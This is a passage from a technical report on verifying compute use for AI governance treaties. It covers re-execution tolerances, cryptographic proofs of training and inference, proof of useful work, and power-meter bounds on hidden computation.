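A tolerance that accepts honest rounding will also accept a deliberate change of the same size. If the verifier accepts any of three tokens at 2 per cent of the positions in a text, an operator could use those choices to hide about 0.03 bits of information per token (2% × log₂ 3), and every answer would still pass. Rinberg and colleagues developed ways to estimate how much honest outputs can vary and tested them on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The limit of about 0.1 bits per token given earlier for the outer network tap is based on their results. Requiring exact agreement would close this gap, which is a good reason to use deterministic kernels where practical.

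Someone also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest operator. With the Qwen model, a different inference program on the same type of GPU produced gaps as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their honest baseline, but acknowledged that the user has to make this judgement. Under a treaty, the operator would benefit from a wide tolerance, so the parties should agree on the reference software before the audit starts.

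Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verifier set the limit by making a small, known change to the reference setup, such as switching to an 8-bit cache, and accepting differences up to the size that change produces. For compute accounting, the change should be one that saves the operator little or no time. Otherwise the tolerance would allow the kind of saving the verifier is trying to detect.

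### Older, consumer and non-NVIDIA chips

The published tests cover a patchy selection of hardware:

| Chip | Exact methods | Statistical checks of inference |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | No test found | No test found |
| T4 | RepOps, in FP32 on one GPU | No test found |
| A40 | Recorded rounding decisions | No test found |
| A100 | RepOps, in FP32 on one GPU | TOPLOC with RTX 4090s; DiFR with H200s |
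| Consumer GPUs | Recorded rounding decisions on the Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti; RepOps matrix multiplication on the RTX 3090 | TOPLOC on the RTX 4090 |
| Non-NVIDIA chips | A RepOps demonstration on ordinary processors | DiFR on public services, without access to the hardware |

Of the older data-centre chips, the A100 has the strongest evidence. Recorded rounding decisions worked on the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, which came out before and after the V100, so they would probably work on the V100 too. The statistical results are harder to apply to the V100 because most are for BF16, which it doesn't support in hardware. A verifier would need to measure normal variation in FP16 or FP32 instead.

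The closest thing to a test on other manufacturers' chips is an audit of five public services that Karvonen and colleagues carried out in November 2025. They sent each service 2,000 prompts for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and checked about 500,000 tokens of its answers against their own copy of the model. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token and the verifier didn't need a seed. Two of the five services, Groq and Cerebras, run models on chips they design themselves. Groq's answers differed less from the reference than answers generated with an 8-bit cache did, which suggests that a verifier can check work from a very different chip without owning one.

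Cerebras's answers differed more, but Cerebras used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the chip from that of the settings. None of these studies reports a controlled comparison for Huawei's accelerators, AMD's GPUs or Google's tensor processing units. Before setting a tolerance for such chips, the verifier would have to run known workloads on them and measure how far honest results differ from its own.

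## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

Re-running a sample requires someone other than the operator to load the operator's weights and data, even if only inside a neutral cluster. A cryptographic proof would remove that step. The operator does some extra computing on its own machines to produce a short file, which the verifier checks without seeing the model, the data or the chips. Checking takes far less computing than the original work. A simple test for matrix multiplication shows how a calculation can be checked without repeating it.

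### Checking a product without repeating it

Suppose the operator claims that *AB* = *C* for three square matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. In Freivalds' test, which carries the name of the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random column of *n* numbers, *r*, and compares

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

If *C* is correct, the two are equal. The test multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, using *n*² multiplications each time. Computing *AB* in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, so the test needs only 3/*n* as many, or about 1/1,365 when *n* = 4,096.

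For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the operator reports a product *C* with 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 2), *Br* is (17, 23) and *A*(*Br*) is (63, 143), while *Cr* is (63, 145). The second numbers differ, so the claim is false. Using *r* = (1, 0) would have missed the error, because it multiplies the column containing the error by zero.

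A false product rarely passes the test if the numbers in *r* are drawn from a large range. When an entry of *C* is wrong, at most one value of the matching number in *r* can cancel the error, whatever the other numbers are. With two billion possible values, the test has at most a one in two billion chance of missing a false product. This bound holds only if the operator commits to *C* before learning *r*.

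However, the test needs exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* add up their numbers in different orders, so even a correct BF16 product can fail. Converting everything to exact integers doesn't fully solve this, because the exact product still differs from the rounded one the GPU produced. The integers are also so long that each operation takes about 121 times as much computation. The verifier also has to see all three matrices. The test would suit integer workloads on a neutral cluster, but hiding the matrices requires additional methods.

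### Turning a network into equations

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three components that recur in proofs of neural networks: commitments, sumchecks and lookups. A proof of inference combines them roughly like this:

1. The operator scales up the model's weights and inputs and rounds them to whole numbers. All further arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which means that only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts.
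2. The operator commits to the weights. This kind of commitment lets it later prove individual values without revealing the rest.
3. It runs the model in this arithmetic, keeps every intermediate value and commits to those as well.
4. For each matrix multiplication, it uses the sumcheck protocol to show that the result is correct.
5. Some functions, such as the exponentials in attention, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the operator shows that every pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
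6. The earlier steps leave a few claims about single values of the committed data, and the operator opens its commitments to prove them.

The layers are linked because each one's output is the next one's input. A proof of training adds equations of the same kind for the backward pass and the weight update.

The sumcheck protocol is what makes the multiplications cheap to check. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of *n* terms. If *n* is 4,096, or 2^12, twelve binary digits are enough to number the terms, and a polynomial *g* in twelve variables can describe them all. The operator claims that

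*v* = Σ *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₁₂), where every *x* is 0 or 1

In the first round, the operator sums *g* over every variable except *x*₁ and sends the result, a short polynomial *g*₁ in *x*₁. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v* and picks a random number *r*₁. The operator then has to show that the sum with *x*₁ = *r*₁, which has half as many terms, equals *g*₁(*r*₁). After twelve rounds, only one value of *g* remains to check.

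An operator that starts with a false *v* has to send a false polynomial. For a matrix product, the polynomials have degree 2, and two different ones agree at no more than two points. If the prime has about 250 bits, the verifier will practically never pick one of those points. One sumcheck can cover a whole matrix, because the verifier can first combine all the entries at random, much as it does with *r* in Freivalds' test.

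These proofs rely on sums that come out the same in any order, so most systems use integers. But the GPU ran the model in BF16 or a similar format, so the proof covers a close copy of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the chips carried out the declared operations. It could also cause problems for inference if a network tap has already hashed the answers, because the integer copy may sometimes choose a different token. The operator might then have to serve customers with the integer version.

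On a mixed or ageing fleet, using whole numbers also lets the operator generate the proof on a different machine from the one that did the work, but the proof then contains no evidence of which chips did the work or when.

### What current systems can prove

Proofs take little computation to check but a great deal to produce. GPUs are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The operator also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

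The table lists results for language models. Most come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, and the last comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | GPT-2, 124 million | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Server without GPUs |
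| zkAgent | A whole generated answer | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per token | Server without GPUs |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 |
| zkLLMPoT | Most of a forward pass over 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 |

These times give a sense of scale but are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in input length, security level and rounding. The forward pass in the zkLLM row would take about a third of a second on an A100 at half its peak rate, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token. Proving it takes roughly 2,400 times as long. An operator that proved one forward pass in 100,000 would add about 2.4 per cent to its computing, so proofs of this kind could cover a small random sample of inference but not all of it.

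Training is harder to prove than inference. VeriLoRA avoids most of the difficulty because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices. Proving a training step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that proves a LoRA step in 16.8 seconds in its least demanding setting. Checking a combined proof of 10,000 steps took 132 milliseconds on a laptop processor, but proving those steps at 16.8 seconds each would take almost two days.

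Kaizen, the best-known proof of full training, has a proving time of 882 seconds per iteration on VGG-11, according to Liang and colleagues. VGG-11 is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as the 100-billion-parameter example used earlier. At that speed, proving 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by not proving the training. The operator commits to a finished model, the verifier then chooses test texts, and the operator proves how well the model predicts them. The work of proving therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The published times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on artificial inputs, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof. The proof doesn't show how much computing the model took to train, but it could help with the rough check based on scaling laws,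 because the verifier would learn the model's loss without seeing its weights.

The most ambitious recent claim comes from the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. That is about 20 times the speed of zkLLM, for a model more than twice the size. Xia and colleagues caution that the only source is the company's blog post, which has not been peer reviewed. If independent tests confirmed the figure, operators could prove a much larger sample of their inference.

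Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed on older chips. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, it needed 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte A100. On an 80-gigabyte A100, it finished in 327 seconds. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried. An operator with only small, old GPUs would probably have to generate its proofs on newer machines, which would then need to hold the operator's model weights.

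Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a zero-knowledge proof of a complete frontier training run would multiply the computing required by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 30-day run on the same cluster would take about 41,000 years. Better software and specialised chips might reduce this overhead a great deal, but it would have to fall several thousandfold before anyone could prove a whole run.

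### Proving only sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proving the whole run is unnecessary. They propose recording enough during training that the verifier can later demand a proof of any small part:

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists every operation and number format, but the verifier only receives its hash.
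2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
3. The operator closes the record, and the verifier then picks a step, an operation and some random entries of its result.
4. The operator loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and feeds the relevant values into a proof program.
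5. The program checks that the values match the published hashes, recalculates the chosen entries and produces a proof that they are correct.

The hashes are organized into Merkle trees, which combine them in pairs until one remains. The operator can then show that any value belongs to the record without revealing the others.

Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the arithmetic that the GPU performed. The program represents the sign, exponent and mantissa of each BF16 or FP32 number as whole numbers and checks that they follow the chip's rounding rules. The team estimates that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Since Freivalds' test doesn't work here, the program recalculates individual entries. If it checks 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error is about 10^−20 when the error affects 1 per cent of all entries, and 63 per cent when it affects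 0.01 per cent.

Even with sampling, a broad check is expensive. For Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs on 1,024 GPUs:

| What the verifier asks for | Proving time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 7 hours | $14,000 |

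The proposed mix of mostly small checks would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million training run. A verifier that only wanted to confirm total compute could spend $15,000 to $25,000, because large discrepancies show up in several places. If a model has wider layers than declared, its weights don't match the published hashes. Extra training steps increase the number of exchanges the taps count. If the operator trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would reveal this with 99 per cent probability, while detecting 10 per cent more data would take 49 checks.

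Nobody has built this system. The operator's total overhead is estimated at 2 to 10 per cent of the cost of training, and the time needed for a working proof of concept at about 36 months. Of this overhead, the team measured only the slowdown from deterministic training, described earlier. The proving times assume that each GPU can handle a million equations per second, a rate the team describes as approximate and possibly optimistic.

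Comparing 2 to 10 per cent with 500,000-fold also exaggerates the improvement, because the 500,000-fold figure is for proving everything, while the 2 to 10 per cent is for making a record from which the verifier can sample. Where a neutral cluster is available, re-execution takes far less compute than a proof. Training on the 2,048 tokens covered by the seven-hour estimate above takes about 5 × 10^15 operations, or ten seconds on one H100 at half its peak rate, whereas the proof takes more than 7,000 GPU-hours. The proof is worth considering mainly if the operator refuses to let its weights leave the building under any conditions.

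The design doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models
- reinforcement learning after the main training run
- training spread over several data centres
- traffic between GPUs in the same server

The first two exclusions seem the most serious because both techniques are now central to the strongest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as examples of large mixture-of-experts models, and they sketch extensions for both techniques.

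The team lists 13 open problems. The one it considers most likely to force a redesign is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the full backward pass of a language model in the GPU's own number formats. The team's first target is a model with just one million parameters. Another problem particularly affects mixed clusters. Different types of chip round differently, so engineers have to write a separate set of equations for each type, and vendors of old chips may have little reason to help.

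Hardware faults could also cause honest operators to fail verification. Large fleets have roughly one undetected calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or between 100 and 1,000 in a run of ten million GPU-hours. An old cluster with worn chips might well produce more. The verifier has to tolerate these errors without letting operators pass off deliberate changes as faults, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

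### Proof of useful work

The proofs described so far show that a result is correct, whereas a proof of work shows that someone did a certain amount of computing. Bitcoin uses proofs of work to decide who may add the next block of transactions, and its computers produce them by calculating enormous numbers of otherwise useless hashes. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) presents a version in which the work is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do anyway.

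The chip's owner chooses two matrices, *A* and *B*, and receives a fresh random seed. A hash of the seed and the matrices determines two noise matrices, *E* and *F*. The chip then multiplies (*A* + *E*) by (*B* + *F*) in small blocks and hashes the partial results as it goes. Occasionally one of these hashes falls below a set threshold, and the owner can submit it as a winning ticket. To recover the useful product, the chip subtracts the effect of the noise:

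*AB* = (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*) − *AF* − *E*(*B* + *F*)

This correction would normally take two more full matrix multiplications. To avoid that, each noise matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one *n* × *d* and the other *d* × *n*. The correction then takes about 4*dn*² scalar multiplications instead of 2*n*³. For *n* = 16,384 and *d* = 128, this adds about 3 per cent to the work of computing the original product.

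If only the final result counted, an owner could choose matrices full of zeros, and the chip would only have to multiply *E* by *F*, which is easy because the noise is thin. Hashing the partial results is meant to prevent this by forcing the chip to do the whole calculation. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that no shortcut gives a significant advantage, but they have not proved it.

A verifier could use the number of tickets to estimate roughly how much work was done. The number is random, but on average it is proportional to the number of multiplications. With 10,000 tickets, the typical error is about 1 per cent. The seed also shows that the work took place after the verifier issued the seed, which an ordinary proof of correctness doesn't show.

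Pearl, a blockchain based on this design, has tested it at large scale. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates that Pearl's network was equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random matrices unrelated to any AI model, and the network accepted 44 of its results from NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The program also ran on ordinary processors and an Apple chip. This is encouraging for older hardware, since the method doesn't depend on enclaves or on one manufacturer.

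The same experiment shows that a ticket is not evidence of useful work. Basu found no sign of AI inference in the most popular mining software and concluded that the network did none. This conclusion is less certain than the experiment, because it relies partly on searching the program for words that would indicate inference, and the worker data came from a group with about a fifth of the network's capacity. But owners can choose their own matrices, and they had a reason not to run a real model alongside, since it would have slowed their mining by an estimated 10 to 30 per cent.

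Under an agreement, the verifier could require the matrices to match the weights and data the operator has committed to. Checking only that they look realistic wouldn't be enough, because Basu found that artificial matrices could pass a simple statistical test with almost no extra overhead. Pearl also works only with small integers, so its current version doesn't support ordinary training in BF16.

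### Work that no proof covers

An operator decides which computations to prove, and it won't volunteer a proof of a forbidden one. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, proofs of useful work therefore provide only a lower limit on the declared work. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. They can help confirm that declared work is genuine, but they don't show that the data centre did nothing else. A valid proof of inference also doesn't necessarily show that the operator used a full-sized model.

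A lower limit is still useful if it is close to the cluster's capacity, because little capacity is then left for other work, but in practice it will rarely be that close. For the month-long run on 10,000 A100s described earlier, even a perfect proof of every training step would account for only 31 per cent of the computation the chips could have done at peak BF16 speed.

A proof of correctness doesn't show how fast the run was, so the verifier would still have to assume an efficiency, as in option A, or measure what the chips did for the rest of the month.

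## Bounding hidden computation with power meters

Every operation a chip executes uses energy, whether or not the operator declares it, so a limit on total energy should also limit total work. An electricity meter is physically separate from the chips, so its reading doesn't pass through hardware or software that the operator controls. Engineers can also install one in an existing data centre. The difficulty is converting joules into operations, which option B requires.

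In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham calculate how much hidden computation is consistent with an energy reading. On an A100, a verifier that knows only the total energy and the declared number format can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. With more information, the figure falls as low as 0.059, but nobody can yet collect all of it in a real data centre.

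### Why joules don't convert directly into operations

A chip's power draw is roughly

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

Here *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the overhead, which includes leakage, cooling and any other power drawn when the chip is idle. If *r* were the same for all work, the verifier could calculate *F* by subtracting *P*₀ from the measured power and dividing by *r*. But *The Joule Point* (2026) reports that one workload drew 2.7 times as much power as another with equal throughput on the same GPU.

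Most of the energy goes into switching circuits between 0 and 1, so the cost of an operation is

*r* = *α* × (*C*/*N*) × *V*²

*C* is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store per volt), *α* is the share of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, *N* is the number of operations completed per cycle, and *V* is the supply voltage. Number format, memory use, the values being multiplied and the clock speed each affect at least one of these.

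Format and memory make the largest difference for individual circuits. Slides by Sze reproduce estimates that Horowitz published in 2014, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule:

| Step | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
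| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 |

Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times after fetching it, so memory adds much less to their energy use than the last row suggests. A program that constantly fetches new data can use far more energy per operation.

The input values also affect power draw, because a circuit uses less energy when its inputs stay the same. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports power measurements for an A100 multiplying large matrices. The chip drew about 239 watts when every position held the same value and 398 watts when the values were random, even though it completed 4 per cent fewer operations per second with random values. Each operation on random values therefore used about 1.7 times as much energy.

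Timing the work doesn't necessarily reveal this. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse) reports that changing only the input values changed an A100's power draw by up to 38 per cent, while the running time stayed almost constant. The trends were similar on the V100 and H100, and weaker on the Quadro RTX 6000. When a chip reaches its power limit, the input values affect its speed instead of its power draw. *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* (Ujeniya, 2025) describes a test of three sets of values on an A40. All three drew the full 300 watts, so a meter would have shown the same reading each time, but the chip lowered its clock most for the random values and so did less work per second.

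Voltage is the hardest factor to observe. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. *Going green* (2022) describes a radio-astronomy program on an A100 that ran 26.5 per cent slower at a lower clock speed but did 58.6 per cent more operations per joule. Its power draw fell from about 252 to 117 watts. A verifier who used power to measure work would have concluded that the work rate fell by more than half, when it fell by about a quarter.

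The relationship is also nonlinear. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) finds that on modern GPUs, voltage barely changes at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the maximum clock speed.

### Deriving the bound

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran. They then calculate how much extra work could fit within the energy that honest work might have used.

Let *D* be the number of declared operations and *X* the number of hidden ones. Each declared operation costs between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ, and each hidden one costs at least *k*. The overhead energy lies between *E*ₘᵢₙ and *E*ₘₐₓ. The verifier can object only if the measured total exceeds the most that honest work could have used:

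*r*ₘₐₓ*D* + *E*ₘₐₓ

If the declared work and the overhead in fact used as little as possible, the rest is available for hidden work:

*kX* ≤ (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + (*E*ₘₐₓ − *E*ₘᵢₙ)

Dividing both sides by *k*, and by the number of operations *M* that the chip could do at peak in the declared format, gives the hidden work as a share of capacity:

*X*/*M* ≤ *sh* + *b*

- *h* = *D*/*M* is the declared utilisation.
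- *s* = (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)/*k* is the uncertainty about the cost of declared work.
- *b* = (*E*ₘₐₓ − *E*ₘᵢₙ)/(*kM*) is the uncertainty about the overhead.

Hidden work also takes time. Even at peak speed, the declared work occupies a share *h* of the period and leaves 1 − *h*. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs *g* times as fast, at most (1 − *h*)*g* fits into that time. Both limits apply, so

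*hidden share of capacity* ≤ min[*sh* + *b*, (1 − *h*)*g*]

The energy limit rises with declared utilisation, because more declared work means more energy whose use is uncertain. The time limit falls. The worst case is where they meet:

*h* = (*g* − *b*)/(*s* + *g*), with a hidden share of *g*(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *g*)

For declared work in FP16 on an A100, the cost ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, the hidden work costs at least 0.51 pJ, and the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. The chip's peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and twice that in INT8, so *g* = 2. One picojoule times a trillion operations per second is one watt, which makes the units easy to handle:

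- *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14
- *b* = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) = 0.26
- *h* = (2 − 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 0.42
- *hidden share* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16

In an hour at 42 per cent utilisation, the chip performs about 4.7 × 10^17 declared operations. These could have used between 520 and 1,030 kilojoules, and the overhead adds about 150 kilojoules of uncertainty. The verifier therefore can't account for roughly 660 kilojoules, enough for 1.3 × 10^18 INT8 operations at the lowest energy per operation. The chip's entire FP16 capacity for the hour is only 1.12 × 10^18 operations. The hidden share can exceed 1 because INT8 runs twice as fast as FP16, so the remaining 58 per cent of the hour is long enough for INT8 operations equal to 116 per cent of the FP16 capacity.

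The operator chooses *h*, which is why the general guarantee uses the worst case. For a particular declaration, the verifier can put in the actual value:

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Above 42 per cent utilisation, the time limit is the lower of the two, and the verifier can calculate it without a meter. So for an efficient training run at 50 or 60 per cent utilisation, the energy total doesn't tighten the bound unless the verifier can estimate more precisely how much energy the computation needs.

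### Measuring the A100

To find the cost of declared work, Kimpson, Baker and Graham multiplied matrices with 2,048 rows and columns in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory arrangement. The cheapest combination, INT8 with zeros, took 0.786 pJ per operation. The most expensive, in FP32, took 19.5. They then estimated how much each factor contributes when the others stay fixed:

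| Factor | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Values | 1.88 |
| Memory arrangement | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |

Confirming the number format therefore removes most of the uncertainty, leaving the FP16 range used above. The memory effect is small because matrix multiplication reuses its data heavily. The team expects the effect to be considerably larger for programs that spend more of their time on memory access.

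The voltage estimate assumes that voltage varies by about 10 per cent in either direction. Other measurements suggest this is reasonable. The radio-astronomy program's energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.59 on an A100. *'Zhores'* (2019), which describes a Russian supercomputer, reports 67.4 billion operations per joule for a V100 at 1 GHz and 47.7 billion at 1.5 GHz, a factor of 1.41. Both measurements include overhead, so they don't isolate the effect of voltage.

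To estimate the overhead, the team measured the chip's power draw in several idle states. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had started and 96.2 watts just after a heavy calculation. Allowing for a 5 per cent measurement error in either direction widens the difference to 41.2 watts.

The team ran a different experiment to measure the energy used by hidden work. They kept the declared work in a ten-second period fixed, added increasing amounts of extra work and recorded how much the total energy rose. The increase was 0.53 pJ per extra operation for INT8 and 0.77 pJ for FP16, or 0.51 and 0.76 pJ at the lower end of the statistical range. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given higher figures, because total energy includes overhead that the chip draws anyway, and the resulting bound on hidden computation would have been too low.

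The figure of 1.16 is deliberately cautious. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses peak speeds from the data sheet. In the team's own programs, INT8 ran only 1.25 times as fast as FP16, and using those measured speeds lowers the bound to 0.91. But in a matched-energy test on another A100, the team hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy total that the verifier would accept. The worst case for a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

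### Narrowing the bound with other information

Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how the worst case falls as the verifier learns more or makes stronger assumptions. Each row keeps everything from the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Change in the formula | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format | None: this is the starting point | 1.16 |
| The clock speed and memory use | Not calculated | No figure |
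| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it | Cost range shrinks from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work is one of two measured transformer configurations | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip with a program loaded | Uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work improves the bound more than any other step that relies on evidence rather than assumptions about the hidden work. The verifier uses the recorded inputs, so it no longer has to allow for every possible set of values. Its own chip may still use slightly more or less energy than the operator's. On three further A100s, energy use agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and the team assumes a remaining difference of 0.05 pJ. If the verifier used another vendor's chip and the difference were 0.2 pJ, the bound would be about 0.54. This is a problem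 for neutral clusters that can't obtain the operator's old hardware.

The figure of 0.34 also holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original run. Suppose the verifier re-runs a job at a high clock speed and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. At a lower clock speed and voltage, the original run might have used a third less, or about 1.46 pJ. The remaining range is then 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05 pJ, and the formula gives a bound of about 0.98. Re-running the job confirms that it took place and shows which values it used, but doesn't reveal how much energy it used on the operator's machine.

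A verifier could learn the clock speed in three ways. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock it by agreement, or a sensor beside the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A circuit that switches at a certain frequency radiates at that frequency, and researchers have measured magnetic signals from GPUs' power supplies. The verifier could then work out the voltage from the chip's known settings. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, nobody can deploy any of these three methods today. An agreement to stay at low clock speeds, where the voltage hardly changes, might reduce the uncertainty, but it would slow the cluster down, and the verifier would still need evidence that the operator was complying.

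The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to hide. The value of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which takes little energy but is useless. More realistic figures come from running one layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, converted mostly to INT8, on real text. The extra energy was 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation in the two configurations tested. A different useful program might use less energy, so 0.071 applies only to these two configurations.

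A verifier mainly worried about secret training could instead assume that hidden work uses a 16-bit format. That changes *g* to 1 and the lowest energy value for hidden work to 0.76 pJ. The bound is then 0.66 with the meter and declared format alone, or 0.23 with re-execution at a known clock speed. The team doesn't combine this with the transformer result, because both assumptions replace the same energy value in the formula.

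In the final step, the verifier excludes the overhead of a cold chip, since a chip that has been working throughout the period can't be cold. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining 0.059. If a trusted sensor could measure overhead directly, the bound would be about 0.030.

### Limits of the measurements

All these values come from one NVIDIA GPU model, one driver, and one cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but the verifier would have to measure their energy use first. The team couldn't set the clock speed on its cluster, so it never tested the effect of changing it, which is the part of the problem that matters most for re-execution.

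The energy readings came from counters on the chips, whereas a verifier would use an external meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham treated these counters as trusted laboratory instruments, but NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter. The 5 per cent allowance comes from documentation for much older chips. On-chip sensors have a mixed record. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which energy figures from NVIDIA's software differed from an external meter's by up to 73 per cent, although that meter measured the whole computer, not just the GPU. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs provide only about ten new readings a second.

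An external meter would avoid some of these faults, but it would also record losses in the power supplies and the electricity used for cooling. Both make the overhead less certain and so raise the bound.

No result yet covers a whole facility. Each chip has its own utilisation and time limit, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among them. A meter that covers many chips measures only their combined energy. Adding up the single-chip figures might therefore give the wrong answer, and the team leaves the correct calculation open.

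The bound also uses only the total energy over a period. A moment-to-moment record of power might tighten it, because real chips can't change speed and power arbitrarily. Such a record might also help with the separate problem of distinguishing kinds of work.

### Where to place the meters

Baker and colleagues compare measuring power at levels ranging from a whole data centre to a single chip. A few standard electricity meters could cover the entire site, but the verifier would have to subtract the energy used by cooling, other processors and network equipment. Metering each chip avoids most of this subtraction, but it needs a small device between every chip and its power supply. Fitting these devices may require changes to the servers, and a large site would need thousands of them.

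The non-GPU power that must be subtracted from a meter reading is substantial. Gregersen and colleagues note that a server with eight H100s needs a supply of 10,000 watts, of which the GPUs can draw 5,600. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of a site with 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, of which the GPUs would draw at most 70.

Equipment that draws constant power adds little uncertainty, because the verifier can measure it once and subtract it. Power that varies for reasons the verifier can't check, such as fan speed or the load on the server's CPUs, is a bigger problem. In the A100 formula, every 10 watts of uncertainty per chip raises the 0.34 bound by about 0.06. That is 80 watts in total for a server with eight chips, so even changes in cooling could matter.

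Meters on the power distribution units, which the verifier may already need to count chip-hours, look like the best compromise for existing sites. Their readings exclude the building's cooling system and could provide a rough energy total, and nobody has to open a server. Meters on individual chips would be worth installing mainly if the verifier had already solved the clock problem, because otherwise the remaining uncertainty about voltage would outweigh the gain in precision.

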